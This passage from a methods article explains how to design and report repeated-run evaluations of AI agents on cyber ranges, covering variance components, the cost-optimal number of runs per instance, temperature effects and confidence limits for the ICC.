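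In a range test, network instances correspond to the psychiatrists. Suppose the instance variance is 4, the variance from the interaction between version and instance is 1, and the run variance is 9. In a crossed design with 24 runs, where each version runs twice on each of six instances, the difference between versions has a standard error of 1.35 steps. If version A runs on three of the instances and version B on the other three, with four runs on each instance, the standard error is 2.20 steps. Matching the crossed design's precision would then take 64 runs on 16 instances.

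### Freezing one source

The evaluator can also hold one source constant and measure the rest. Thirty runs from one snapshot use all 29 degrees of freedom to estimate the variance within that instance, and the interval for that variance runs from 0.63 to 1.8 times the estimate. This is the best of the four designs for an evaluator who only wants to know how erratic the agent is on one fixed network.

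One could also make 15 runs from the snapshot and 15 on fresh instances, then subtract the first variance from the second. The difference estimates the instance component, but imprecisely. At an ICC of 0.3, its standard error is 154% of the true value, compared with 92% for 15 pairs, and a test of the variance ratio detects the component 16% of the time, compared with 31%. The subtraction also assumes that repeated runs vary as much on the snapshot as on other instances, which the data can't confirm.

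Lowering the temperature can move variance from within questions to between them. Miller gives an example with true/false questions that the model answers in a single token. At temperature 1, the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which gives a variance of 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. At temperature 0, the model always chooses its likelier answer, so it consistently gets half of the questions right and the other half wrong. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and repeated answers can no longer reduce any of it. If the chances lie between 1/3 and 1 instead, temperature 0 also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

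The coding experiments showed that agents vary even at temperature 0, so the effect would be less clear on a cyber range. An evaluator who sees the run component fall after lowering the temperature should still check whether the instance component has risen.

### How many runs an instance should host

The designs so far count runs, but instances cost money too. Let an instance cost *c_I* and a run cost *c_R*. With *I* instances and *K* runs on each, the total cost is *I*(*c_I* + *Kc_R*), and the variance of the mean is (σ²ₐ + σ²ₑ/*K*)/*I*. For a fixed total cost, the best *K* makes the product of the two as small as possible. The number of instances cancels from the product, which leaves

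$$(c_I + Kc_R)\left(\sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}\right)$$

One part of this grows with *K* and another shrinks. They balance at the value given by the square-root rule from the first range example:

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_I}{c_R}\times\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_a^2}}$$

With a run variance of 9 and an instance variance of 4, the best number of runs per instance is 1.5 when a new instance takes as many resources as a run, and 3 when it takes four times as many. If a new instance takes no resources, the formula gives less than one run, so the evaluator should make one run per instance, as Mahmud and colleagues did with their rewritten code.

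The variance of the estimated mean changes little near the optimal number of runs per instance. When an instance costs the same as a run, the variance is 4% above its minimum with one run per instance and 2% above with two. The second run also makes it possible to identify the instance component. When an instance costs four times as much as a run, two to five runs per instance keep the variance within 7% of the minimum, but one run puts it 33% above. If the assumed ratio of the variance components is wrong by a factor of four, the evaluator makes half or twice the ideal number of runs, and the variance of the mean rises by only 12%.

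This is fortunate, because the guess usually comes from a small pilot. The paper mill study used three observers to estimate the variance between observers, and it warns that the estimate is likely to be uncertain. It also describes a comparison of strategies for rating hairdressers' working postures from video stills, in which the best was for four observers to rate each still once. It adds that this may not hold if observers differ little, each observer is inconsistent, and hiring another observer costs much more than asking for a repeat rating. Those are the conditions under which the formula gives a large *K*.

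The cost of a run should include the work that follows it. If someone spends an hour reading each log to check the score, that hour can cost more than the tokens, which makes instances relatively cheaper and lowers the best *K*. With three levels, the evaluator can minimise the three-term variance of the mean directly. *Design and Sampling Plan Optimization for RT-qPCR Experiments in Plants* uses the same formula to decide how many times to repeat each of three laboratory steps when measuring gene activity in blueberries.

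### Reporting a level that the design could not identify

Evaluators should report how many instances, seeds and runs they used. Miller recommends printing the number of clusters beside the number of questions. For a range test, "30 runs" could cover 30 instances or only one, and the reader can't judge the interval without knowing which.

If the design doesn't separate two components, the evaluator should report their sum and name what it contains. For one run on each of ten fresh instances, the label would be "total variance (instances, scaffold seeds and model sampling)". For ten runs from one snapshot, the evaluator should either limit the claim to that instance or show how the interval widens under several assumed values of the instance variance.

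If a Bayesian model has divided the sum anyway, the evaluator should label the split as an assumption and show a second split based on another plausible prior. Hardy and colleagues likewise warn that priors can't connect parts of the data that share no models or scaffolds.

When there are fewer than about five instances, it is often more honest to treat them as fixed effects. The evaluator then publishes each instance's mean and makes no claim about other networks. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects when I have fewer* explains that fixed effects give the same estimates as random effects with infinite between-group variance, so no instance's mean moves towards the others. With only two runs per instance, these means will be noisy.

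An estimate of zero needs an upper limit. If the mean squares for instances and runs are exactly equal, the estimate is zero by any method, and the 95% interval for the ICC extends from 0 to the following limits.

| Runs | Instances × runs | Upper limit for the ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 2 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 6 × 5 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 20 × 5 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 60 × 5 | 0.10 |

An estimate of zero instance variance is compatible with instances accounting for up to four-fifths of the total variance after ten runs, but at most a tenth after 300. A report on 30 runs might therefore read: "We ran six instances five times each, with a new scaffold seed for every run. The estimated instance variance was 0, and the 95% interval for the ICC was 0 to 0.51. The variance within instances combines scaffold seeds and model sampling, which this design does not separate."
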